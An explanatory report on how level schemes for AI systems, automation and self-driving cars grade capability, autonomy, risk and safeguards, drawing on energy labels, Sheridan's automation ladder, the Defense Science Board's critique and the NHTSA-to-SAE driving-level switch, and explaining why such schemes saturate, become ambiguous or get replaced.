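# Why autonomy and capability levels for AI systems become ambiguous or obsolete

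## What level schemes do and how they go out of date

Household appliances sold in the European Union carry a label that grades their energy efficiency with a letter. In 2006, roughly two-thirds of the refrigerators and washing machines sold were rated A. By 2017, well over 90% were rated above A, in the added classes A+, A++ and A+++, according to the European Commission's *European energy labels* (2021). A shopper who still took an A as a recommendation would by then have picked one of the least efficient machines in the shop. The Commission returned to a scale from A to G and initially kept class A empty to leave room for better machines.

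The energy label is a level scheme, an ordered set of named or numbered classes for sorting things. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have built many such schemes for AI systems and attached duties to the levels. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk tiers. SAE, a standards body for engineers, numbers the degrees of driving automation from 0 to 5, and the AI company Anthropic has tied sets of protections to its models' abilities. Many of these schemes changed soon after they were introduced.

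### Four things that levels grade

Level schemes for AI grade capability, autonomy, risk, safeguards, or a mixture of these. Capability is what a system can do when it is well prompted and equipped. Autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding, approving or watching. Risk is how likely the system is to cause harm in a given use, and how bad that harm would be. Safeguards are the protections around the system, such as filters on its output, checks on who may use it and security against theft. A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers a duty for the developer once a model has it. A safeguard standard is the set of protections that a given level requires.

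A single AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to take actions as well as answer questions) can show that the four can vary independently. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent that can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest of their five levels, the user plans the work and does the searching, while the agent suggests queries and summarises a report when asked. One level up, the agent reads and summarises, while the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. Higher still, the agent draws up the plan, carries it out and comes back with questions. At the top level, the user can only watch. The model, the tools and the request stay the same throughout, so the agent's capability does not change. Feng and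 colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy as a matter of design.

The risk an agent poses depends on its job, even when the agent itself doesn't change. A wrong figure in an economics summary is embarrassing, but a wrong figure in a summary that a doctor uses to choose a treatment could injure someone. *Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) makes the same point about a language model used both to summarise articles and for clinical decisions. Safeguards can also vary while the model stays the same. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos.

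The four influence one another. An agent too weak to finish a job can hardly finish it unattended, and a new tool adds to what an agent can do and often to the damage it can cause. But a grade on one is a poor guide to the others. Feng and colleagues mention an agent that can use only a calculator but works through large volumes of sums in the background, unsupervised.

### What levels are for

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of classification in medicine and government, defines a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some kind of work. People use AI levels partly to describe systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues that without gradations, regulators would hold very different agents to the same standards, which would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

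Levels also determine what oversight and safeguards a system should get. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for agents with little autonomy, and continuous monitoring with a way to override them for highly autonomous agents. Anthropic (2026) describes its first policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which a model that passed a stated level of ability would get stricter safeguards.

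Level schemes also divide responsibility between maker and user. At the lowest level in Feng and colleagues' scheme, the user owns the whole workflow and so is responsible for a bad plan. At the fourth level, the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs approval in specified risky situations, and only the maker seems able to answer for what happens in between. Driving levels similarly split the work of driving between a car and the person in it.

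Finally, levels help people in different jobs coordinate. Bowker and Star use the term "boundary object" for something that several communities share, loosely defined in common use and more tightly defined within each community. A level number can work like this for an engineer, an insurer and a regulator, provided they all take it from the same scheme. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, also sets out a rival ladder in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' ladder, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. Two companies could therefore agree on "level 3" and mean different things by it.

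The case for levels is still strong. They are short enough for a contract or a headline, and people remember them. They are also easier to enforce than a long description, because an inspector can check whether a system has the protections its level requires. Engin and Hand think fixed categories increasingly fail for AI, but they grant that discrete labels give engineers concrete targets and let policymakers impose proportionate obligations. They want to keep categories and base them on measured quantities, as doctors do when they define "overweight" and "obese" as starting at a body mass index of 25 and 30.

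An untidy classification can still be useful. Bowker and Star write that an ideal classification applies consistent principles, has classes that do not overlap, and covers everything in its field. None of the working systems they examined had all three properties. The International Classification of Diseases, which health authorities use to record illness and causes of death, sorts by at least four different principles, yet it has been in use since the 1890s.

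### One order from several dimensions

Level numbers mostly indicate order rather than quantity. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, gives an order but no meaningful distances between steps. Its values could be changed from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 7, 50 without losing information, because the order stays the same. Equal differences are meaningful on a temperature scale, and on a scale of length ratios are meaningful too. Autonomy levels are ordinal, so one cannot conclude from the numbers that level 4 is twice as autonomous as level 2, or that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

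Averages can therefore mislead. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* compares one group rated 4, 4 and 4 with another rated 5, 4 and 1. The first group has the higher average, 4 against 3.33. If the ratings 1 to 5 are renumbered as 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200, their order stays the same, but the second group now has the higher average, 101 against 100. Stevens did not want to ban averages on ordinal scales, because they often lead to useful results in practice, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

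The trouble grows when a scheme merges several dimensions into one ladder. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid this by grading agents separately on autonomy, efficacy (how far an agent can change its surroundings, and whether those are simulated or real), the complexity of its goals, and generality (how many kinds of task it can handle). They give these grades to four systems, one of which, AlphaGo, is a program that plays the board game Go:

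| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Even on autonomy and generality alone, whether the Waymo car or ChatGPT-3.5 belongs on the higher level depends on how the grades are combined. The car has 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, and the chatbot has 2 and 3, so adding the grades puts the car ahead by 6 to 5. But both grades are ordinal, so the third step of generality could be numbered 5, and the steps above it raised to match, without changing their order. The chatbot would then be ahead by 7 to 6. Comparing the systems' best grades puts the car ahead, and comparing their worst grades produces a tie. No fact about either system determines which rule is right, so whoever builds the single ladder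 has to decide how much autonomy is worth how much generality.

Some systems rank in the same order under any reasonable weighting of the columns. Claude with tools, for example, is at least as high as AlphaGo in every column and higher in three. Three of the six pairs in the table have a clear order like this. A single column can also combine different properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grade merges an agent's causal power with its type of environment, and they say that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

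Voting among the dimensions does not remove the difficulty. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared language models on accuracy, speed and brevity, and ranked one model above another if it won on two of the three. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity, so the rankings form a circle and no model is best. Searching over sets of three such measures, Gordienko and colleagues found circles in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

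This rests on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. When at least two criteria rank at least three options, no rule for combining the rankings can do all of the following: accept every possible combination of rankings, always return a coherent overall order, respect unanimity, keep any one criterion from dictating the result, and order each pair of options solely by how the criteria rank that pair. Level schemes can sometimes avoid this problem because real criteria do not produce every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko and colleagues looked for cases where the models can be placed along a line so that each criterion ranks one point highest and ranks models lower the further they lie from it. In such cases, majority voting among the criteria works. For about 41% of the combinations of models and measures they tried, the pattern held in all 57 subjects. So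 a single scale of levels can be sound while the systems on it fit this pattern, and stop being sound when somebody builds one that is high on one dimension and low on another.

### Five ways a scheme ages

The refrigerators were measured correctly, but their grades show saturation, the point at which so many products or systems reach the top that a grade or test no longer separates them. Saturation is at least predictable, and the new energy label plans for it. *The New Energy Label Back to the A-G Scale!* (2017), from the consumer organisation BEUC, gives the condition for the next rescaling as 30% of products in class A, or 50% in A and B together.

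Sometimes nobody can tell whether a system has reached a given level. An energy class is based on measured electricity use, but no comparable measurement exists for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Saturated tests can cause this ambiguity. If a model fails easy tests of a dangerous skill, its developer can argue that the risk is low. Passing them removes that argument but doesn't prove that the risk is high.

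A scheme can also go out of date because the systems it grades change after they are graded. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that tools, memory or a new setting can alter an agent's grades while the underlying model stays the same, and they ask when one agent becomes a different agent. A grade can become wrong even if the software doesn't change. Engin and Hand describe credit-scoring programs that lenders classed, accurately at first, as "decision support", but that came to make the decisions in practice because human reviewers increasingly deferred to them.

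People look for ways around labels that cost them money. Bowker and Star describe how nineteenth-century health authorities quarantined ships returning from Mecca and gave each a clean bill of health once it had waited out the delay. A black market in clean bills soon appeared. Makers of AI systems can get a better label legally, because they partly control how autonomous their systems are. If they add a button with which a person approves each action, the system moves down a level. But Engin and Hand note that reviewers in content moderation may face so many outputs that their approval is superficial. A maker could therefore earn the lower label with little change in who or what really makes the decisions.

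Finally, a scheme can go out of date when the developer keeps the levels but removes the duties attached to them. Anthropic at first promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The roadmap of protections in the company's February 2026 policy consists of public goals that are not hard commitments. A level with no duty attached can still describe a system, but a regulator or a rival can no longer infer from it what the developer will do.

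### Revision and replacement

When a level scheme goes out of date, its maintainers can revise or replace it. A revision keeps the levels and makes old and new classifications comparable, while a replacement drops the old levels for different ones. The level names do not reliably show which has happened. The European Commission (2020) warned that a refrigerator in class A+++ could move to class C on the new energy label, and a dishwasher in class A++ to class E, though neither had become less efficient. This change was closer to a replacement, because the label kept the letters A to G but changed their meanings, so shoppers cannot compare an old A with a new one.

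Comparison is easier when the classes are based on a measured quantity. If doctors changed the threshold for "overweight", every patient would keep the same body mass index, and a clerk could easily reclassify the old records. Changing a threshold still changes the statistics, though. Engin and Hand cite shifts in the diagnostic thresholds for autism in 1987 and 1994 that directly affected how many people received the diagnosis.

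A scheme can change often and still be useful. Health authorities have revised the International Classification of Diseases roughly every ten years since the 1890s, and hospitals still depend on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Whether those revisions maintained or weakened the policy depends on what happened to the levels and the duties. Bowker and Star observe that standards are hard and expensive to alter once many people rely on them, and Engin and Hand warn that changing categories too quickly leaves companies unsure what the rules are and may be a reaction to noise. A scheme can also fail because nobody updates it, as class A did when refrigerators improved but its definition stayed the same.

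## Automation levels in human-factors research and the US military

Many of today's autonomy scales go back to a list of ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank, two engineers at MIT, wrote for work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate undersea vehicles, especially the mechanical arms and sensors used to find and recover objects. No robot of the time could do a one-off job on the seabed on its own, and a breakdown there was expensive. It was more practical to have a computer help the operator, who still did the planning and made most of the decisions. Designers then had to choose how much of each decision the computer should take over, and the levels described the options.

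Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the ten levels. In paraphrase, they are:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything, without help |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
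| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer acts and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, and ignores the person |

The ladder's steps differ in several ways, although they are numbered as a single scale. From level 2 to level 4, the computer suggests fewer options. If the person does nothing, the computer waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the computer does the same work, and only what it tells the person changes.

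Sheridan explained in 2018 that the levels in the list were never "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020). He gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated cars as an example of levels that did not suit their setting.

### One level for each function

Parasuraman and colleagues kept the levels but assigned them to four separate functions rather than to the whole system: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In a hospital, for example, a monitor can highlight abnormal symptoms, one program can combine them into a diagnosis, another can recommend a treatment, and a pump can deliver the drug. With separate levels, the diagnosis can be fully automatic while a doctor chooses the treatment unaided.

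A system then has four grades. If one system does more of the analysis and another does more of the decision-making, neither ranks clearly higher, as with the Waymo car and ChatGPT-3.5.

In the 2000s, a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework that grades a vehicle on how complex its mission is and how difficult its environment is, as well as how little it depends on people. A robot that crosses a busy market unattended is as independent as one that crosses an empty car park, but it scores higher on environment. ALFUS also lets users combine the detailed scores into a single level of up to 10, which again means weighting one dimension against another.

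### A drone with several levels at once

A military drone might fly its route by itself but fire only with a person's approval. On the ten-level ladder, its steering is at level 7 because it moves between waypoints on its own and always shows the operator where it has gone. Its attacks are at level 5 because the software proposes a target and waits for approval. The average is level 6, where the computer gives the person a limited time to object and then acts, but the drone does neither task that way. Rating the whole drone at level 7 would hide the fact that a person approves every shot, and rating it at level 5 would suggest that a person approves every turn.

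A drone's automation levels can also change in flight. Many drones return to base automatically if they lose their radio link, and until the link returns nobody can veto their actions or ask about them. The four-function model accounts for part of this because it grades deciding and acting separately. But navigation and attack each involve all four functions, so a drone that does both needs a profile for each, and a third for when the link fails.

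### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the US Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy. The report came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. The task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of autonomy levels and had seen the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions. It found the levels "not particularly helpful" for designing autonomous systems.

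One of the Board's objections was that a system such as a drone can be at more than one level at once. A mission consists of many functions, several of them running at the same time, and each can divide the work between person and computer differently. The Board thought that Sheridan's levels were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given time during a mission. It thought planners had misread them to mean that a vehicle has one level throughout and that each level is a harder engineering goal than the last.

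This misreading led programmes that set out to reach the next level to add functions to the computer, whether or not those were what the crew most needed. The Board wrote that designers then neglected the displays and tools that show operators what the system is doing, and that the services had to fill the gaps with extra staff. It also thought that talk of levels added to commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. It argued that all military systems have some human supervision and that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is.

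In place of levels, the Board offered a framework that looks at a design in three ways:

- **By role.** Designers ask what the computer does for the operator who controls one vehicle and its sensors, for the team leader who plans the mission, and for the commander who oversees many vehicles.
- **By phase.** They ask how the division of work changes between preparation, the main part of the mission and the return. A drone might take off and land by itself but need a person to revise its plan when the weather turns.
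- **By trade-off.** They ask what a gain in one respect costs in another. The Board lists five pairs of competing aims: the best performance in expected conditions against resilience to surprises, efficiency against thoroughness, central against distributed control, local against global views, and short-term against long-term goals.

The Board illustrated the first of these trade-offs with surveillance drones. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85 around the clock, which was more than the system was designed for. A single patrol of unmanned aircraft commonly needed 170 people to support it. An autonomy level for the aircraft would not have reflected this need for staff, because the extra work was on the ground.

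The framework suits designers and buyers, who can ask its questions about each new system, but it is much less useful to regulators. It has no classes, so nobody can attach a duty to "level 3" or check whether a system has reached it.

### What the Department of Defense did next

*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) set out the plans of the Defense Department's autonomy research group, which Bornstein led, and began with the Defense Science Board's definition of autonomy and three-part framework. This is good evidence that the department's research planners took up the framework, but weaker evidence that it changed how the services designed or bought drones. The Board returned to autonomy in a 2016 study, which concentrated on making systems trustworthy and getting people to trust them.

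The department still needed categories for weapons because it had to decide which weapons required special approval. Its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in November 2012, classifies them mainly by one function, the selection and engagement of targets. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a person has selected. According to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), the Board's later study stressed that the directive did not prohibit the development of lethal autonomous weapons but required a much more rigorous review.

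Under this rule, the drone that needs approval to fire is semi-autonomous, however well it navigates, because a person chooses each target. The directive avoids the problem with the ten levels by grading only target selection, the function its duty concerns. People can still dispute what counts as "selecting" a target, especially if the software proposes targets and the person nearly always agrees.

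### Do levels predict how people perform?

While the Board was objecting to levels as a plan for building systems, psychologists were using them to predict how people work with automation. Their main prediction, called the "lumberjack effect" after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation should improve results and reduce workload while it functions, but make results worse when it fails. For example, a surgeon with a highly automated navigation aid should work faster and more accurately than one with a simpler aid, but should have more trouble if the aid makes a mistake. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, gives a reason to expect this: the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know what is going on and to be able to take over.

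*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes the main evidence, a meta-analysis that Linda Onnasch led in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch's team counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation on a function, or if it automated a later function, such as deciding as well as analysing. This rule doesn't rank two systems when one has the higher level and the other automates the later function, but none of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

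The team ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by how people did with them, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The result is +1 if the rankings match completely, −1 if they are opposite, and 0 if there is no pattern. The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
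| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing the state of the system) | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages went in the predicted direction, though the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Six of the experiments compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose or recommended an action. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the second figure is based on only two experiments because the other four didn't measure it.

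In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that this evidence came mostly from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used other participants. They compared these four with an experiment of their own and found no consistent pattern. The five correlations for performance while the automation worked were −0.82, 0, 0, 0 and +1. They accepted that the lumberjack effect might hold for simple work, but saw little reason to expect it in a power station or a cockpit.

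Some of those zeros may mean very little, however, because the meta-analysis treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. An experiment too small to detect an effect was therefore counted as showing none. Endsley later pointed out that one of the four experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition.

### The control-room test

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the prediction on professionals, using data from a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. Eight licensed crews worked through operating procedures in four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation. In each scenario a valve failed to close. Under the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have less work but understand the plant less well and handle the fault worse.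 Jamieson and Skraaning found no such differences in workload or fault handling, and the crews' understanding of the plant (their situation awareness) improved as automation increased.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, and made five objections:

- The automation never failed. A valve failed, while the computer that guided the crews through the procedures kept working, and good guidance could well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
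- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings of how far they felt out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

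Endsley accepted the last four objections but sided with Jamieson and Skraaning on the first, because the broken valve was typical of many real failures. She added that the next three stuck valves would hardly have surprised the crews after the first. She also reviewed a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and classed 58% as cases in which the crew had lost track of the situation. This shows that the problem is not confined to students. But the list leaves out flights that went well, so it cannot show whether more automation makes such accidents more frequent.

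The control-room experiment therefore does not refute the lumberjack effect. It lacked the routine measure needed to do so, and with eight crews, its finding of no difference is weak evidence that there is none. Jamieson and Skraaning have a stronger case when they say that the effect lacks good support in complex work. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis had few studies of real operators, and they also say that whether the effect applies to such work is an open question.

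### Can anyone assign the levels?

In 1998, for an earlier study in the same research programme, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic power-station scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, later tried to check the sorting against records of what the plant's automatic devices did. They counted how often controllers, protections and automatic programs had acted, added up how long they had been active, and in some formulas subtracted the work that operators did by hand. The formulas' results differed from one another and from the experts' sorting, and almost any classification of a scenario was possible.

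The objections to the control-room test do not affect this result. It has its own limits, because the study deliberately let the level of automation vary with the task, and a busy scenario is harder to grade than a single device. But automation level and task also vary together in real work. If experts with full records of a plant cannot agree on how to grade it, a rule that depends on the grade will be hard to enforce.

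Some people who use automation daily have reached a similar view. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had first given their pilots strict definitions of automation levels. The airlines dropped the levels after trying them in training and in flight, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. Their revised policies let pilots choose the combination that suits the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker from the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is weaker evidence than the airlines' experience, since it comes from a show of hands at one workshop.

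David Kaber, an engineer who has run many of the experiments, wanted to improve the levels instead. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that his article opened a journal's special issue on the subject. Jamieson and Skraaning wrote their 2018 paper in response. By their account, Kaber agreed that the experimental results were inconsistent, but thought that levels were convenient and that researchers had nothing better to offer designers. He called for more detailed models of how people respond at each level, and cited SAE's adoption of driving levels as a sign that levels were useful. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would fix a concept that had predicted so poorly, and thought that the lack of a replacement was no reason to keep it. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replied that the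 existing model could address some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified parts of it and elaborated others.

Designers still use levels, often in a more modest role. Endsley treats the level of automation as one of several design choices, along with which function to automate and when. *Designing by Degree*, a recent conference paper, presents levels as part of a shared language for designers of human-machine teams, which is close to what Sheridan had wanted levels to be.

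## How the first US vehicle automation levels were replaced

From 2014 to 2016 the United States had two numbered scales for automated driving, and "Level 4" meant something different on each. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, had published five levels in May 2013. SAE published six in January 2014, in its J3016 standard. In September 2016 NHTSA replaced its own levels with SAE's. Journalists still use SAE's levels to explain self-driving cars to the public, as Božović (2026) did in the Engadget article *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

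### NHTSA's five levels

NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* was advice to the states. Several had passed laws allowing self-driving cars on their roads, and both the states and the companies testing the cars wanted to know how to do this safely. NHTSA saw "a fair amount of confusion" between crash-avoidance systems, cars that communicate by radio and cars that drive themselves. It arranged them all on one continuum:

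- At Level 0 the driver alone controls the steering, brakes and throttle, though the car may give warnings.
- At Level 1 the car automates one control function, or several that work independently of each other.
- At Level 2 at least two functions work together, so drivers can take their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals but must keep watching the road.
- At Level 3 the driver can stop watching but must be available to take over after a comfortable warning.
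- At Level 4 the car drives itself for an entire trip, and nobody has to be available to take over, or even be on board.

NHTSA recommended that states allow Levels 3 and 4 only for testing, with a licensed driver in the driver's seat. It called its guidance provisional and knew of no existing Level 4 systems.

### SAE's six levels and their German model

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had meanwhile sorted automated driving into five categories for a study of its legal consequences: driver only, assisted, partial, high and full automation. SAE's committee compared these with NHTSA's levels and spoke to both organisations. According to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the second edition of J3016, the committee largely adopted the German categories and added a sixth level for systems that can drive anywhere.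 SAE named this new top level "full", so the German "full" became SAE's "high", and the German "high" became "conditional". The international carmakers' association, OICA, also adopted the German categories and aligned them with SAE's, including the sixth level.

The committee objected that NHTSA graded whole vehicles, although one vehicle can have several features that work at different levels. It also objected that NHTSA counted systems that act only for a moment, such as electronic stability control, which corrects a skid without changing the driver's job. Finally, it considered NHTSA's descriptions a poor basis for technical standards or laws because they were loose and mixed with statements about what ought to happen. SAE was judging a rival scheme, but NHTSA's text supports the first two objections, since it classifies "vehicles" and gives automatic braking as an example of Level 1.

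The two schemes compare as follows:

| What the system does | NHTSA (2013) | SAE J3016 |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the driver but controls nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Brakes or corrects a skid for a moment in an emergency | 1 | 0 |
| Continuously steers or controls speed, but not both | 1 | 1 |
| Steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road | 2 | 2 |
| Does all the driving in some conditions, and relies on a person to take over when asked | 3 | 3 |
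| Does all the driving on part of a trip, and can stop safely if nobody takes over | 3 (closest fit) | 4 |
| Does all the driving for whole trips within one district | 4 | 4 |
| Does all the driving wherever a person could | 4 | 5 |

A driverless shuttle confined to one business district and a car that can drive to any address in the country both meet NHTSA's definition of Level 4, which requires a vehicle to manage an entire trip but not every possible trip. NHTSA may have had the car in mind, since it named the level "full self-driving automation". But building the shuttle is a very different task, because its makers can map every street it will use and keep it in the garage when it snows.

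SAE put the shuttle at Level 4 and the go-anywhere car at Level 5, which left room on the scale for later progress. Waymo's driverless taxis are at SAE's Level 4, and Level 5 remains hard to achieve. On NHTSA's scale, the taxis would already be at the top level, along with any car that could drive anywhere.

Converting an NHTSA level to an SAE level requires knowing more about the system. A system at NHTSA Level 1 could be at SAE Level 0 or 1, one at NHTSA Level 3 could be at SAE Level 3 or 4, and one at NHTSA Level 4 could be at SAE Level 4 or 5. The 2016 change therefore replaced NHTSA's levels rather than revising them. The change probably took little work because there was little to reclassify. In 2013, NHTSA knew of only a few Level 2 systems and even fewer at Level 3.

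### How J3016 assigns a level

J3016 looks at who performs the "dynamic driving task", which is everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It leaves out choosing the destination. The level of a feature depends on the answers to four questions, asked in this order (SAE splits the first into two):

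1. Who steers and controls the speed? If the driver does both, the feature is at Level 0. If the system does one of them, it is at Level 1. If the system does both at once, go on to the next question.
2. Who watches the road and responds to what happens there? If the driver does, the feature is at Level 2. If the system does, go on.
3. Who provides the fallback, meaning who takes over when something breaks or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for? If a person does, the feature is at Level 3. If the system does, go on.
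4. Is the system limited to certain roads, speeds, weather or other conditions? These conditions are its operational design domain. A system with such limits is at Level 4, and one without them is at Level 5.

A feature that drives in motorway traffic jams steers and controls the speed, so it is at Level 2 or above. It also detects other cars and responds to them, so it is at least at Level 3. If it reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it is at Level 3 if it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over and relies on them to do so, and at Level 4 if it can pull onto the hard shoulder and stop by itself. It cannot be at Level 5, because it works only on motorways.

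The system's control must also be sustained, meaning it continues from one event to the next and responds to them. Ordinary cruise control holds a set speed whatever the car in front does, so SAE leaves it at Level 0, whereas NHTSA had counted it as Level 1. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, is at SAE's Level 1. Even a Level 5 car has to manage only what a human driver could, so it may pull over and wait out a blinding snowstorm.

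SAE writes that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". No set of tests can establish a feature's level, because the level depends on what its designers expect the person to do. A Level 3 feature stays at Level 3 even if the person responsible for taking over falls asleep, and a Level 5 feature stays at Level 5 even if it encounters one road it can't handle. This keeps levels stable, but it also means that makers grade their own products.

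SAE assigns levels to features, so a car's level at any moment is that of the feature in use. The same car might have adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. This avoids the mistake that the Defense Science Board had found in military planning, where people gave a whole drone a single level.

SAE acknowledges that the division of work between person and system is independent of the conditions in which the system operates, and says it combined the two into one scale in J3016 "for simplicity". As a result, a Level 4 feature that parks a car at walking pace ranks above a Level 3 feature that handles motorway traffic, though driving in motorway traffic may well be harder. SAE's remedy is to state the operational design domain along with the level, as in "Level 4 in designated urban centers". This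 description is clear, but the level number alone is easier to remember and advertise.

### The switch in 2016

NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) explained briefly that it adopted SAE's levels because several definitions were in circulation and a single standard would bring clarity and consistency. It did not argue that SAE's levels were more accurate or mention any fault in NHTSA's own. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reported that the choice of standard had been contested until then. Some people in the industry and the media had taken NHTSA's 2013 wording for a competing standard, or even a joint one. SAE and the carmakers' association had both built on the German categories and NHTSA had not, so NHTSA could end much of the confusion by dropping its own levels.

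Under the voluntary policy, NHTSA used the levels to decide which vehicles needed closer attention. It called vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 "highly automated" because at those levels the system monitors the road. It asked their manufacturers for a safety assessment of each system, covering 15 areas such as cybersecurity, crash protection and fallback. Manufacturers assigned the levels themselves, and NHTSA would review their choices and tell them if it disagreed.

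Makers had to describe each system's operational design domain as well as its level, and NHTSA wanted a new assessment if a software update changed, for example, the roads or speeds the system could handle. NHTSA also foresaw that a driver might switch on several Level 0 or Level 1 systems at once and in effect have a Level 2 system, and it expected makers to submit an assessment for such combinations too.

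NHTSA adopted SAE's numbers but described the levels inaccurately. Its summary said the levels classified vehicles, one of the faults SAE had found in the 2013 scheme. It also said a Level 3 system does "some parts of the driving task", whereas in J3016 a Level 3 system does all of the driving while it is switched on. Readers of the summary could easily have confused Level 3 with Level 2.

### What the revisions changed

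SAE published the second edition of J3016 in the same month as NHTSA's policy. SAE called the changes substantial, but it kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of the 2014 levels. The new edition clarified what separates Levels 0, 1 and 2 and explained which systems the levels do not cover. It largely replaced the term "driving mode" with "operational design domain" and added many examples.

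The second edition also advised against the words "autonomous", "self-driving" and "driverless", which people were using for any system at Level 2 or above. The standard's title changed too. The first edition covered "Automated Driving Systems", according to OEM Off-Highway's *Automated driving*. SAE now reserved that term for Levels 3 to 5 and used "driving automation systems" for Levels 1 to 5.

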